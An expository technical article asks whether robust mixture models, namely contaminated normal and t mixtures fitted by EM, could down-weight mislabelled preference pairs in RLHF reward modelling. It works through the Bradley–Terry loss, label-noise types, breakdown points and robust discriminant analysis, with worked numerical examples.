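# Robust mixture models as a way to down-weight mislabelled human preferences in reward modelling

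## Reward models, preference labels and mixture models

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on human judgements about which of two responses is better, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the scores stand in for human judgement, mistakes in the judgements carry over into the language model's training. Statisticians have long had models for data that contain outliers. Two of these, mixtures of contaminated normal distributions and mixtures of t-distributions, are fitted with an algorithm that gives outliers less weight. Whether the same weighting can find and discount wrong human judgements depends on how closely those judgements resemble outliers.

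### Pairwise preference data

Each data point is a pair of responses to one prompt, with a label recording which one an annotator chose. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how these labels are usually collected. Annotators see both responses and mark their preference on a scale that runs from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. Reward model training usually discards the strength of the preference and keeps only which response was preferred. Lambert also points out that both responses may be wrong, since the label records only that one is better than the other. There is therefore generally no answer key to check a label against.

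A flip is a recorded label that reverses the judgement the annotation should have captured, and the flip rate is the probability of a flip. Data collectors try to keep it low. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe NVIDIA's procedure for doing this in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They drew two models from a pool of 17 to answer each prompt, and asked three to five people to compare the answers independently on a six-step scale and justify their rating in a sentence or two. They dropped a pair if any annotator found neither response valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three annotations that agreed most, discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. They also excluded pairs from reward model training if the average rounded to a tie. Filters like these are good at catching one annotator's error, but they miss errors that all three annotators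 share.

Agreement was lower in older datasets. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites early RLHF work in which agreement was about 63% between Anthropic researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI labellers. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that disagree with a classifier's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback (which a language model labelled), 39% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a collection from online forums. These shares are not error rates, because a flag can mean a wrong label, a close call or a classifier that cannot predict the data. The last explanation is hard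 to rule out when the share is near one half, as it is for SHP.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a positive strength p, and that an annotator prefers response i to response j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, gives

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

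The function σ is the logistic function. The reward model supplies the scores. In the standard design that Lambert describes, it is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the internal state at the end of a response into a single number. The margin m is the score of the response recorded as chosen minus the score of the other one. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

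loss = −log σ(m).

The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 2.13 at a margin of −2. A negative margin means the model ranks the pair in the opposite order to its label.

A label with a negative margin may reflect ordinary variation rather than a flip. Even when the scores are exactly right, Bradley–Terry gives an annotator a 12% chance of choosing a response that scores two points lower. A flip is a reversal on top of that variation. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *When Human Preferences Flip*. In their model, an annotator first forms a judgement according to Bradley–Terry, and then an outside factor, such as distraction, may reverse the recorded label.

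Many experiments on noisy labels skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains the language model itself on the pairs. Each response has an implicit reward, β log(π / π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities of the response under the model being trained and a frozen reference model, and β is a constant. The difference between the two responses' implicit rewards replaces the margin in the same loss.

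### The pull of one wrong label

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin m is −(1 − σ(m)), so each training step pushes a pair's margin upwards in proportion to 1 − σ(m), the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. A label therefore has more effect on training when the model gives it a low probability. This is useful with clean data, because a pair that the model already ranks correctly provides little new information. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of their method without this factor can cause the language model to degenerate.

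The same factor does damage when a label is wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each on the same pairs in a different order, and averaged the ten margins for every pair. One pair, whose prompt asks how to study efficiently for a test, had a mean margin of −5.86, and they class its label as incorrect. At that margin a model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.3%, so the factor is 0.997 out of a possible 1. If the annotator had recorded the opposite choice, the margin would be +5.86 and the factor only 0.003. The first factor is e^5.86, or about 350, times the second, so it would take about 350 correctly labelled copies of the pair to hold the margin at 5.86 against the one wrong label.

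By the same arithmetic, one flip among k correct copies of a pair keeps the margin from settling above log k, which is 4.6 for one flip in a hundred labels. Real datasets seldom contain exact copies, so a wrong label instead affects what the model learns about the features the pair shares with other pairs, which is harder to trace. For the aggregate effect, Xu and colleagues cite a result by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flips can lower the trained model's win rate by 30%.

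### Mixture models and EM

A mixture model is a probability model in which each observation comes from one of several unobserved groups. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (Green, 2017) describes this as two draws. The first draw is a group g, with probability η_g, the group's share of the population. The second is the observation y, from that group's distribution f(y | θ_g), where θ_g is the group's parameters, such as its centre and spread. Summing over the groups gives the density of the data, Σ η_g f(y | θ_g).

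The best-known early use of a mixture model is from 1894, when Karl Pearson fitted two normal distributions to the biologist Walter Weldon's measurements of female shore crabs. Weldon had measured the ratio of forehead to body length, and suspected that the histogram was lopsided because the population was splitting in two. Simon Newcomb had already used a mixture in 1886 to model outliers, which is closer to the purpose discussed here.

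The difficulty in fitting a mixture is circular. Anyone who knew which group each observation came from could estimate each group separately, and anyone who knew the groups' parameters could work out the likely memberships. Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between the two. The E-step computes, for each observation and each group, the probability of membership given the current parameters:

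weight of y in group g = η_g f(y | θ_g) / Σ_h η_h f(y | θ_h), where h runs over all the groups.

The M-step re-estimates the parameters, counting each observation in each group by its weight there. The likelihood of the data never decreases from one round to the next, but the process can stop at a local maximum that is not the best solution overall.

A mixture model can be fitted to six measurements, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8, by assuming that they come from two equally common normal groups, each with a standard deviation of 1, and estimating the two unknown centres. If the initial guesses are 2 and 6, the measurement 4 lies halfway between them and gets a weight of 0.50 in each group, while 3 gets a weight of 0.98 in the lower group. Each new centre is the average of all six measurements, using their weights in that group, which gives 2.28 and 6.77. The measurement 4 is now nearer to the lower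 centre, so its weight there rises to 0.91.

| | Lower centre | Upper centre | Weight of 4 in the lower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 2.00 | 6.00 | 0.50 |
| After one round | 2.28 | 6.77 | 0.91 |
| After two rounds | 2.47 | 7.35 | 0.99 |
| At convergence | 2.50 | 7.49 | 0.99 |

Adding a seventh measurement of 20, perhaps a typing error, destroys the grouping that the model had found. An observation's weights across the groups always sum to 1, so the stray value can't have a low weight in every group. It gets a weight of almost 1 in the upper group, and in the next round the upper centre jumps to 11.65. The measurement of 7 then starts to shift towards the lower group, and 8 soon follows. After four rounds the upper group contains only the stray value and is centred on 20, while the six real measurements share a single group centred on 4.17. Contaminated normal and t mixtures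 guard against this with a further weight inside each group, which shrinks as an observation's distance from the centre grows.

### Three kinds of label noise

How well such weighting can work depends on how the label errors arise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the usual definitions, adapted here to preference pairs. Under symmetric noise, every label has the same probability of being flipped. Under class-dependent noise, that probability depends only on the true class, which for a pair is whether the better response came first or second. Under pair-dependent noise, which most papers call instance-dependent, it varies with the content of the prompt and the responses.

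Some authors name roughly the same categories by analogy with missing data: "noisy completely at random", "noisy at random" and "noisy not at random". *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) cautions that this partition is not universally accepted. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) illustrates the terms with crowd labelling: a worker's random slips are noise completely at random and probably easy to fix, while examples that people find hard to classify produce noise not at random, which looks harder to fix.

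Errors in preference data seem mostly to be of the harder kind, which depends on the content being labelled. Pan and colleagues argue that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, and Xu and colleagues call the assumption that errors are independent of the content ungrounded. The kind of noise can matter as much as the amount. Islam and colleagues created wrong labels by degrading the inputs, for example by blurring images, and then having a pool of classifiers label them. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on these labels in ways that they did not at comparable noise levels when the errors came from fallible raters.

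### The argument by analogy

Robust mixture models give less weight to observations that lie far from the rest of their group. If wrong preference labels are outliers of the same kind, a similar weighting should reduce their influence. The equivalent for preference pairs is a flip mixture, which treats flipped and unflipped labels as two hidden groups and weights each label by the inferred probability that it is unflipped. Extending the reasoning from outliers to wrong labels requires four premises.

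1. A wrong label departs from the structure of the rest. In a reward model, that means a clearly negative margin. Wang, Zheng and colleagues sorted held-out pairs by mean margin and had the language model GPT-4 label them afresh. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins and on only 16% of the 500 with the lowest, which is encouraging, though GPT-4 is no answer key either. Near a margin of zero, agreement was 54%, little better than chance.

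2. Errors are not systematic. Lambert lists several habits that can creep into preference data, among them a taste for long answers, for certain formatting and for flattery. If annotators often pick the longer response where they should have picked the more accurate one, their errors form a pattern that the reward model can learn. Where the habit is common enough, the correct labels are the ones that stand out.

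3. Errors are independent. EM in its basic form treats every observation as a separate draw. If a whole team of annotators misreads the same guideline, the resulting flips arrive together and each makes the others look more plausible.

4. The fitted structure does not bend to fit the errors. The stray value of 20 broke a model with two adjustable numbers. A reward model has vastly more, and it can memorise a wrong label until the margin turns positive and the sign of trouble disappears. Developers commonly train reward models for a single pass over the data to limit overfitting, according to Lambert. Some resistance does show up in practice: about 25% of the pairs on which Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained their ten models still had a negative mean margin afterwards.

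The following sections set out how the robust weights work and then test the premises in turn.

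## How contaminated and t mixtures down-weight atypical observations

Mixtures of contaminated normals and mixtures of t-distributions keep the E-step of an ordinary mixture and add a second weight. An atypical observation must still be assigned to some group, but it counts as less than a full member. In both models, the second weight comes from assuming that observations in the same group can be drawn from distributions with different spreads. An observation far from the centre was probably drawn from a distribution with a wide spread, so it carries little information about where the centre is.

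### The contaminated normal mixture

A contaminated normal distribution mixes two normals that share a centre. The larger component holds the "good" points and the smaller, wider one holds the "bad" points. The names refer only to distance and imply nothing about why a point is far away. The distribution dates back to work by John Tukey in 1960. Punzo and McNicholas (2013), in *Parsimonious mixtures of multivariate contaminated normal distributions*, made every group of a mixture a contaminated normal, which gives the density

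f(x) = Σ_g π_g [ α_g φ(x; μ_g, S_g) + (1 − α_g) φ(x; μ_g, η_g S_g) ].

Here φ is the normal density, and group g has a share π_g of the population and a centre μ_g. A proportion α_g of the group's points are good, and the covariance matrix S_g describes their spread. The covariance matrix of the bad points is η_g times S_g, where the inflation factor η_g is always above 1. (In the previous section η stood for a group's share, but from here on it is the inflation factor.) The algorithm estimates α and η along with the other parameters, so the analyst does not have to choose them. Punzo and McNicholas keep α above 0.5, on the usual assumption that at least half of the points are good.

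Each observation now has two hidden variables, one for which group it belongs to and one for whether it is a good or bad point of that group. Each round of the algorithm has the five steps below, which omit group subscripts where the meaning is clear without them.

1. Compute z, the probability that the observation belongs to the group. This is the ordinary E-step, with the contaminated normal as the group's density.
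2. Compute v, the probability that the observation is a good point if it belongs to the group: v = α φ(x; μ, S) / [α φ(x; μ, S) + (1 − α) φ(x; μ, ηS)].
3. Turn v into a weight, w = v + (1 − v)/η.
4. Re-estimate the group's share as the average of z, and α as the average of v weighted by z. The new centre is the weighted mean Σ zwx / Σ zw, and the new covariance matrix is Σ zw(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ / Σ z, where the sums run over the observations.
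5. Re-estimate η, holding the other parameters at their new values.

A point that is certainly good has a weight of 1 in step 3, and one that is certainly bad has a weight of 1/η. A measurement with η times the variance contains 1/η as much information about the centre, so a statistician who knew the point was bad would also give it a weight of 1/η.

Punzo and McNicholas find the new η by a numerical search, but setting the derivative to zero gives it directly. The new η is the average squared distance of the bad points, weighted by each point's probability of being bad, divided by the number of dimensions p. The farther out the bad points lie, the larger η becomes and the less they count.

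The squared distance δ = (x − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ) is all that v depends on, apart from the parameters. In one dimension, δ is the square of the number of standard deviations between the point and the centre. Writing out the two normal densities in step 2 gives

v = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · η^(−p/2) · exp[(δ/2)(1 − 1/η)]),

which falls steadily as δ grows. Punzo and McNicholas print this formula with the square root of η in place of η^(p/2), which is correct only in one dimension. Multiplying a p-dimensional covariance matrix by η multiplies its determinant by η^p, and the normal density divides by the square root of the determinant. (The likelihood in the same paper does contain the factor p.) The slip would matter to anyone who copied the formula. With α = 0.9 and η = 20, a point at a squared distance of 9 should have a weight of 0.39 in one dimension but 0.73 in two, where such a distance is less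 unusual. The printed version gives 0.39 in both.

### The t mixture

The t mixture replaces the two possible spreads with a continuous range. Peel and McLachlan (2000), in *Robust mixture modelling using the t distribution*, describe each observation as two draws within its group. The first is a number u from a gamma distribution whose shape and rate both equal ν/2, so its mean is 1. The second is the observation itself, from a normal distribution with centre μ and covariance matrix S/u, so a small u gives a wide spread. Averaging over u produces the t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, whose tails are much heavier than a normal's when ν is small. As ν grows, u concentrates around 1 and the t-distribution approaches the normal.

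The E-step has to infer u from the observation. The gamma distribution makes this easy, because after the observation u still follows a gamma distribution, now with parameters (ν + p)/2 and (ν + δ)/2. The mean of that distribution is the weight:

w = (ν + p) / (ν + δ).

The new centre is again Σ zwx / Σ zw, and the new covariance matrix has the same form as before. The analyst can fix ν in advance or let the algorithm estimate it for each group by solving an equation in one unknown. Estimating ν makes the degree of robustness depend on the data.

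Peel and McLachlan point out that the contaminated normal has the same construction as the t distribution, except that u takes only two values, 1 with probability α and 1/η with probability 1 − α. The weight v + (1 − v)/η is therefore the expected value of u given the observation, as in the t model.

### How the two weights differ

The table gives both weights in one dimension, for a contaminated normal with α = 0.9 and η = 20 and for a t-distribution with ν = 4.

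| Squared distance | Standard deviations from the centre | Probability of being good, v | Contaminated-normal weight | t weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A t weight can exceed 1 because only relative weights matter for a weighted mean. A point two standard deviations from the centre counts for half as much as a point at the centre under the t model, and 89% as much under the contaminated normal. About 5% of the points in a clean normal group lie farther out than that, so a t-distribution with so few degrees of freedom down-weights a fair amount of ordinary data. The contaminated normal's weight drops sharply only beyond two standard deviations. Its v falls below 0.5 at 2.8 standard deviations, and by four the weight is close to its floor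 of 1/η.

The contaminated model's floor on the weights, 1/η, is a weakness mainly when η is fixed. A point's pull on the centre is its weight times its distance, so with η fixed at 20, a point 100 standard deviations away would pull with a force of 5, more than any good point could. Under the t model, the pull at that distance is 0.05 and keeps shrinking as the point moves away. Re-estimating η removes most of this difference. If a group has one bad point, η rises to about δ/p and the weight falls to about p/δ, so the pull also shrinks with distance. Peel and McLachlan note that the point's effect on the estimated spread, by contrast, stays bounded under the t model as the point moves away but never vanishes.

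Only the contaminated normal gives a probability that a point is bad, which is 1 − v, because it assumes a distinct class of bad points. In the t model, each observation has its own u from a continuous range, and no value of u separates good points from bad. To flag outliers, Peel and McLachlan compare each squared distance with the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, which is 3.84 in one dimension. The user has to pick the percentile, and this one flags about 5% of the good points even when the model is exactly right. *ContaminatedMixt* (Punzo, Mazza and McNicholas, 2016), which documents software for fitting the contaminated model, presents automatic detection as the model's main advantage over t mixtures. However, the accuracy of the probability depends on the assumption that bad points come from a wide normal distribution around the same centre as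 the good points.

Either weight is enough to recover the grouping in the previous section's small example, where a stray value of 20 ruined a grouping whose upper centre had been 7.49. With the same starting point and the parameters in the table, the contaminated normal mixture gives the stray value a weight of 0.05. The upper centre settles near 7.8 under this mixture and near 7.6 under the t mixture, and the lower centre hardly moves in either case. Re-estimating η for the upper group would raise η well above 100 and bring the contaminated model's upper centre even closer to 7.5.

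### Tests with known outliers

On 30,000 simulated datasets, Punzo and McNicholas compared an ordinary normal mixture, a t mixture, a contaminated normal mixture and two models that handle outliers with a uniform distribution. Each dataset had two groups measured in two dimensions, with 30% of the points in one group and 70% in the other. They generated the data in five ways, used samples of 100, 200 and 500 points, placed the groups either far apart or close together, and drew 1,000 datasets for every combination. They set the number of groups to two in every fit.

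The table shows the average percentage of points that three of the models put in the wrong group, for close groups and samples of 500. The percentages in the last two rows cover only the genuine members of the groups.

| How the data arose | Normal | t | Contaminated normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal groups, no outliers | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| t-distributed groups (ν = 4 and 10) | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
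| Contaminated normal groups (10% and 20% bad points) | 29.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Normal groups, 1% of points replaced by distant outliers in one region | 6.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Normal groups, 5% of points replaced by noise over the whole area | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The contaminated mixture did no worse than the normal mixture on clean data. It did much better when the bad points were numerous and very spread out, and moderately better when there were a few outliers. When the groups were t-distributed, it did not improve classification, and its estimate of one group centre was more biased than the normal mixture's (0.65 against 0.58 in the worst coordinate), although the estimate varied much less from sample to sample. The contaminated mixture also did better than a normal mixture with an added uniform component in the last row, even though the uniform component matched how the noise was generated.

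The two robust models differed more in how they flagged outliers. In the same setting, with noise over the whole area, the t mixture with its 95th-percentile rule flagged 92% of the outliers and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the good points. The contaminated normal mixture flagged 86% of the outliers and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the good points. Punzo and McNicholas do not count every missed outlier as a failure, since such noise sometimes lands inside a group. In a separate example with 20 noise points, the contaminated model flagged 15. The other five lay within one of the groups, so no weight that depends on distance could have identified them.

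Tests on real measurements show how the weights respond to a recording error. Peel and McLachlan altered one measurement of one crab in a set of 50 male and 50 female blue crabs, then used normal and t mixtures to separate the sexes. The normal mixture misplaced up to 50 crabs, in several cases because it put the altered crab in a group of its own, while the t mixture always misplaced 18 to 20. Punzo and McNicholas ran a similar test with two measurements per crab, replacing one crab's shell length of 23.8 mm with each of thirteen false values in turn, from 10 to −50 mm. The normal mixture misplaced 14 to 21 of the other crabs, while the t mixture always misplaced 13 and the contaminated normal mixture always misplaced 12.

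| False length (mm) | t weight | Contaminated-normal weight | Estimated η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0297 | 0.0219 | 46 |
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0071 | 141 |
| −20 | 0.0029 | 0.0022 | 464 |
| −50 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 | 1,284 |

The contaminated weight is 1/η here because v was practically zero in every case. As the false value moved away, η grew with the square of the distance, as its formula implies. The contaminated model flagged only the altered crab each time, while the t mixture's rule flagged eight or nine crabs.

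A low weight means that an observation is atypical, not necessarily that it is wrong. In their last example, Punzo and McNicholas fitted the models to 13 chemical and physical properties of 178 Italian wines from three grape varieties, without giving the algorithm the varieties. The contaminated model recovered all three perfectly, but it classed 26 wines as bad points, including 22 Grignolino wines, almost a third of that variety. Nothing suggests that anyone had measured or labelled these wines wrongly, and the competing models also classified Grignolino least accurately.

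### Symmetry, starting values and degenerate fits

Both models place the outliers symmetrically around the centre of a group. Punzo and McNicholas state that their model cannot accommodate outliers that lie mostly to one side or form their own tight cluster, and suggest shifting the centre of the bad component as a possible remedy. This weakness did not appear in the simulation with outliers in one region, perhaps because those outliers made up only 1% of the data.

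*Robust Cluster Analysis via Mixture Models* (McLachlan, Ng and Bean, 2006) shows that a t mixture can handle scattered outliers but fail when they are tightly clustered. McLachlan and colleagues added 20 outliers to 600 points from three normal groups. When the outliers were scattered around the edges, a t mixture found the three groups and a normal mixture did not, although both started from the same partition, produced by standard k-means clustering. When the outliers were packed into a small square, the t mixture did no better than the normal one from that start. It found the right groups only when started from a version of k-means that ignores half of the data, and the normal mixture failed even then. Allowing a fourth group solved the problem for both models because that group could hold the outliers, but an analyst has to know that a fourth group is needed.

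The example also shows that the result depends heavily on the starting point, because these algorithms, like EM in general, can stop at a local maximum. Punzo and McNicholas suggest starting from a fitted normal mixture, with every v at 0.999 and every η at 1.001. This guarantees that the final likelihood is at least as high as the normal mixture's, which helps in comparing the models, but outliers may already have distorted the starting solution. *ContaminatedMixt* also offers k-means and random starts, and lets the user supply initial values. An analyst who already knows which group some observations belong to, or whether they are good or bad, can hold those labels fixed throughout the fit.

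The fit with the highest likelihood may be useless. If a group centres on a single observation and its spread shrinks towards zero, the density at that observation grows without limit, and so does the likelihood of the whole dataset. Maximum likelihood therefore needs a restriction, such as a minimum spread or a limit on how much the groups' spreads may differ. Punzo and McNicholas left such restrictions out of their algorithm because they had no general rule for setting the thresholds.

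### How many outliers it takes

Statisticians measure robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of added observations that can drive an estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. The breakdown point is one half for the median of a single sample. Hennig (2004) proved in *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures* that t mixtures have a breakdown point hardly better than that of normal mixtures. If the number of groups is fixed at s, r added points can break down the estimates for r groups, for any r below s, so one outlier can ruin the estimates for one group however large the dataset is. The proof assumes only that each group's density is continuous, symmetric, positive everywhere and decreasing away from its centre. A contaminated normal with fixed α and η also meets these conditions.

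Leaving an outlier in the tail of a group lowers the likelihood more as the outlier moves away, whereas giving it a group of its own and merging two real groups lowers the likelihood by a roughly constant amount. Beyond some distance, the merger fits better. A heavy tail can increase that distance greatly but does not remove the problem. Hennig took 50 points in two groups of 25, centred on 0 and 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and looked for the position at which one extra point would get a group of its own. This was about 15 for a normal mixture, 800 for a t mixture with three degrees of freedom, and 3.8 million for a t mixture with one. The exact values depend on the minimum spread he allowed.

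McLachlan and colleagues also conclude that a t mixture breaks down with almost as few outliers as a normal mixture, but that the outliers have to be much larger. In data with natural limits, a value 800 standard deviations out may be impossible, and then the theorem matters less than it appears to. The theorem also concerns the global maximum of the likelihood, which an algorithm with a sensible start may never reach. The t mixture is also more resistant to losing every group at once. Outliers must make up at least 1/(ν + 1) of the data to break all its groups, or 20% when ν = 4, whereas s outliers are enough to break all s groups of a normal mixture.

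Estimating the number of groups from the data protects against gross outliers far more than changing the tails does, because each outlier can then form its own small group without affecting the other groups. When Hennig let a standard criterion choose the number of groups in his example, it would have taken more than 650,000 gross outliers to break the normal mixture. But thirteen extra points spaced evenly between 1.8 and 3.2, in the gap between the two groups, were enough to make the criterion merge the groups, even though none of these points was far from the rest of the data.

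### Regressions and truncated likelihoods

The models so far only describe observations, whereas a reward model predicts a label from the content of a pair. A mixture of regressions is closer to this because it predicts a response y from predictors x, with a separate relation for each group. *Robust mixture of experts modeling using the t distribution* (Chamroukhi, 2017) uses t-distributed errors in such a model and also lets the groups' shares depend on the predictors. The squared distance now measures only how far the response lies from the group's predicted value, in units of the group's spread.

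That leaves the fit sensitive to extreme predictor values. Suppose that ten observations have x = 1 and y = 1, an eleventh has x = 100 and y = 0, and the model is a line through the origin. The least-squares slope is 0.001, whereas the ten alone would give a slope of 1. The errors are 1.0 for each of the ten good observations and 0.1 for the outlier. Any weight that falls with the size of the error will be larger for the outlier than for the good observations, because the outlier has already pulled the line towards itself.

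Zhang and Hao (2026), in *Robust Mixture Regressions and EM Algorithms via the Log-Truncated Likelihood*, propose a different way to limit large errors, and are explicit that it does not solve this problem. Their starting point is the score, the function that determines how hard an observation pulls on the fit. If u is the error divided by the group's scale, a normal model has a score of u, which grows in step with the error. They replace it with

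ψ(u) = sign(u) · log(1 + |u| + |u|^β / β), with β between 1 and 2,

and build a probability density from it by integrating the score and taking the exponential of the negative result. Because the density is a proper one, the E-step works as usual, and no round lowers the likelihood as long as each update passes a check. The density has light tails, lighter than any exponential distribution's. Its robustness comes entirely from the slow growth of the score, so a model can resist outliers without assuming that they are common.

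With β = 2, dividing the score by the error gives weights of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.64 at two, three and four scale units, against 1 at the centre. These weights fall much more slowly than either weight in the table above. At 100 units the pull is 8.5, compared with 100 in a normal model and 0.05 in a t model with ν = 4. A distant observation's influence therefore grows without limit, though only logarithmically. The predictors multiply the score in the formula for an observation's influence, so an extreme x can still dominate the fit. Zhang and Hao deal with degenerate solutions more directly than Punzo and McNicholas did, by setting lower and upper bounds on each group's scale and a minimum for its share.

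The gains in Zhang and Hao's experiments are mostly small. They simulated two regressions with 1,000 observations and measured the mean squared error of the coefficients over 100 repetitions. With normal errors, this rounded to 0.0039 for both the new method and a normal mixture. With one-sided, heavy-tailed Pareto errors (tail index 3), it was 0.079 for the new method and 0.098 for the normal mixture. A method based on Huber's loss, which limits the influence of large errors, did far worse in the Pareto case, at 0.79, but slightly better than the new method with the most widely spread symmetric errors. On a French dataset of 16,181 motor insurance claims, the root mean square prediction error on a logarithmic scale was 1.1264 for the new method and 1.1266 for the normal mixture. Zhang and Hao did not test t or contaminated normal mixtures, and they list both among the methods that still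 need to be compared with theirs.

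## Atypical observations, wrong labels and close calls

A low weight doesn't always mean that a label is wrong, as the Grignolino wines in the previous section showed. A point can be far from the group its label names because it belongs to another group, or because it resembles nothing else in the data. A mislabelled point can also be near the centre of the group its label names.

### Five points with the same label

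Suppose groups A and B are equally common and normally distributed, with means of 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1 each. The boundary is at 2, where a point is equally likely to come from either group. An analyst fits one contaminated normal to the points labelled A and another to those labelled B. The label fixes each point's group, so the algorithm only has to infer the second weight, the one for atypical members of a group. The table shows that weight for five points labelled A, with α = 0.9 and η = 20 as before.

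| Position | Kind of point | Weight under label A | Probability of group B | Distance from the likelier group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Typical of A | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0 |
| −4 | Unlike both groups | 0.07 | 0.00 | 4 |
| 8 | Unlike both groups, on B's side | 0.05 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 4 | Typical of B | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2.1 | Near the boundary | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.9 |

The points at −4 and 4 have identical weights, but the label at 4 is almost certainly wrong, while the point at −4 is unusual for A and would be even more unusual for B. This difference hardly matters for estimating A's centre, since neither point should count for much. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to correct labels or have a model learn from rare but correctly labelled examples.

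Suppose that the point at 2.1 really belongs to B. Its weight is 0.84 under the wrong label and would be 0.88 under the right one, so the error barely changes its weight. About 2% of genuine A points lie at least that far to the right, and nothing in the data distinguishes this point from them. It also does more harm than the obvious error at 4, because its pull on the centre (weight times distance) is 1.8 rather than 0.3.

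The last two columns of the table can separate outliers from wrong labels. *Robust discriminant analysis* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2024) plots essentially these two quantities against each other. The researchers estimate each class's centre and spread from the most compact subset that contains a fixed share of its points, 75% in their example. For every point, they compare the probability of the best alternative class with that of the recorded one. If the alternative is more probable and the point lies close to it, they suspect a wrong label. If the point is far even from the alternative, as at 8, it is probably an outlier. *Class maps for visualizing classification results* (2020) used the distance from the recorded class instead, which puts outliers and wrong labels in the same corner of the plot.

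Hubert and colleagues tried this on 180 simulated points, with eight wrong labels and 13 outliers. After they set aside 11 points that were far from both classes, the classifier agreed with 92.3% of the remaining labels. That figure counts the eight mislabelled points as mistakes, even though the classifier put them in their true classes. Counting them as correct would raise it to about 97%. *Silhouettes and quasi residual plots for neural nets and tree-based classifiers* (2021) used the same plots on neural networks and found a picture that plainly belonged in the frog class but had another label, as well as correctly classified aeroplanes that were far from every class.

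### Comparing clusters with labels

In *Robust supervised classification with mixture models*, Bouveyron and Girard (2009) propose robust mixture discriminant analysis, a three-step method that finds the groups before using the labels.

1. Fit an ordinary normal mixture with K clusters to the points, ignoring the labels. This gives P(cluster j | x), the probability that point x belongs to cluster j.
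2. Estimate r_ij, the probability that a member of cluster j belongs to class i. With the clusters held fixed, the best values maximise the sum over all points of log Σ_j r_cj P(cluster j | x), where c is the point's recorded label and the r values for each cluster sum to 1.
3. Classify any point with P(class i | x) = Σ_j r_ij P(cluster j | x).

When the clusters are well separated, r_ij is the share of cluster j's labels that name class i. If 90 of the 100 points in a cluster have the label A and ten have the label B, the values are 0.9 and 0.1. The classifier assigns all 100 points to A, including the ten whose labels are inconsistent with the cluster. Wrong labels therefore don't change the class assigned to a cluster's points as long as correct labels are the most common. A point midway between this cluster and one with the opposite shares gets a probability of 0.5 for each class, so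 the method cannot settle close calls either.

Wrong labels cannot distort the clusters, because the labels are not used to form them. With two classes, only K numbers depend on the labels. Giry Fouquet, Fauvel and Mallet (2021), in *Fast estimation for robust supervised classification with mixture models*, proved that the second step is a convex problem, so it has no inferior local solutions, although the clustering step still does.

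Bouveyron and Girard tested the method on 1,383 images of handwritten 2s and 4s, with labels switched at random. It continued to perform well up to a contamination rate of 0.4, while ordinary discriminant analysis deteriorated at much lower rates. In their formula, however, the probability of switching a label to each alternative is the contamination rate divided by the number of classes. With two classes, a rate of 0.4 may therefore mean that only 20% of the labels were wrong.

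They also tried errors that were not random. The task was to locate objects such as motorbikes in photographs. They labelled every patch of a photograph "object" if the object appeared anywhere in it, which mislabelled all the background patches in that photograph. The best average precision on the easier test set was 0.287, compared with 0.318 when the labels came from boxes drawn around the objects. Similar background presumably also appeared in photographs without the object, where it was labelled correctly, and these correct labels could outweigh the wrong ones.

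The number of clusters involves a trade-off. Giry Fouquet and colleagues trained each method on about 900 images of the ten handwritten digits and measured its accuracy on other images.

| | No wrong labels | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust mixture discriminant analysis, 30 clusters | 91.7 | 91.5 | 91.0 |
| Robust mixture discriminant analysis, 130 clusters | 97.7 | 93.7 | 81.6 |
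| Random forest | 96.7 | 94.1 | 86.2 |

With 130 clusters, each vote counts only about seven labels and can easily go wrong. With 30 clusters, each vote counts about 30 labels, but the clusters are too coarse to separate all the digits. The method can tolerate 50% wrong labels here because the errors are spread over nine other digits, so the correct digit is still the most common label. A preference label has only one alternative, so at a flip rate of 50% it would carry no information.

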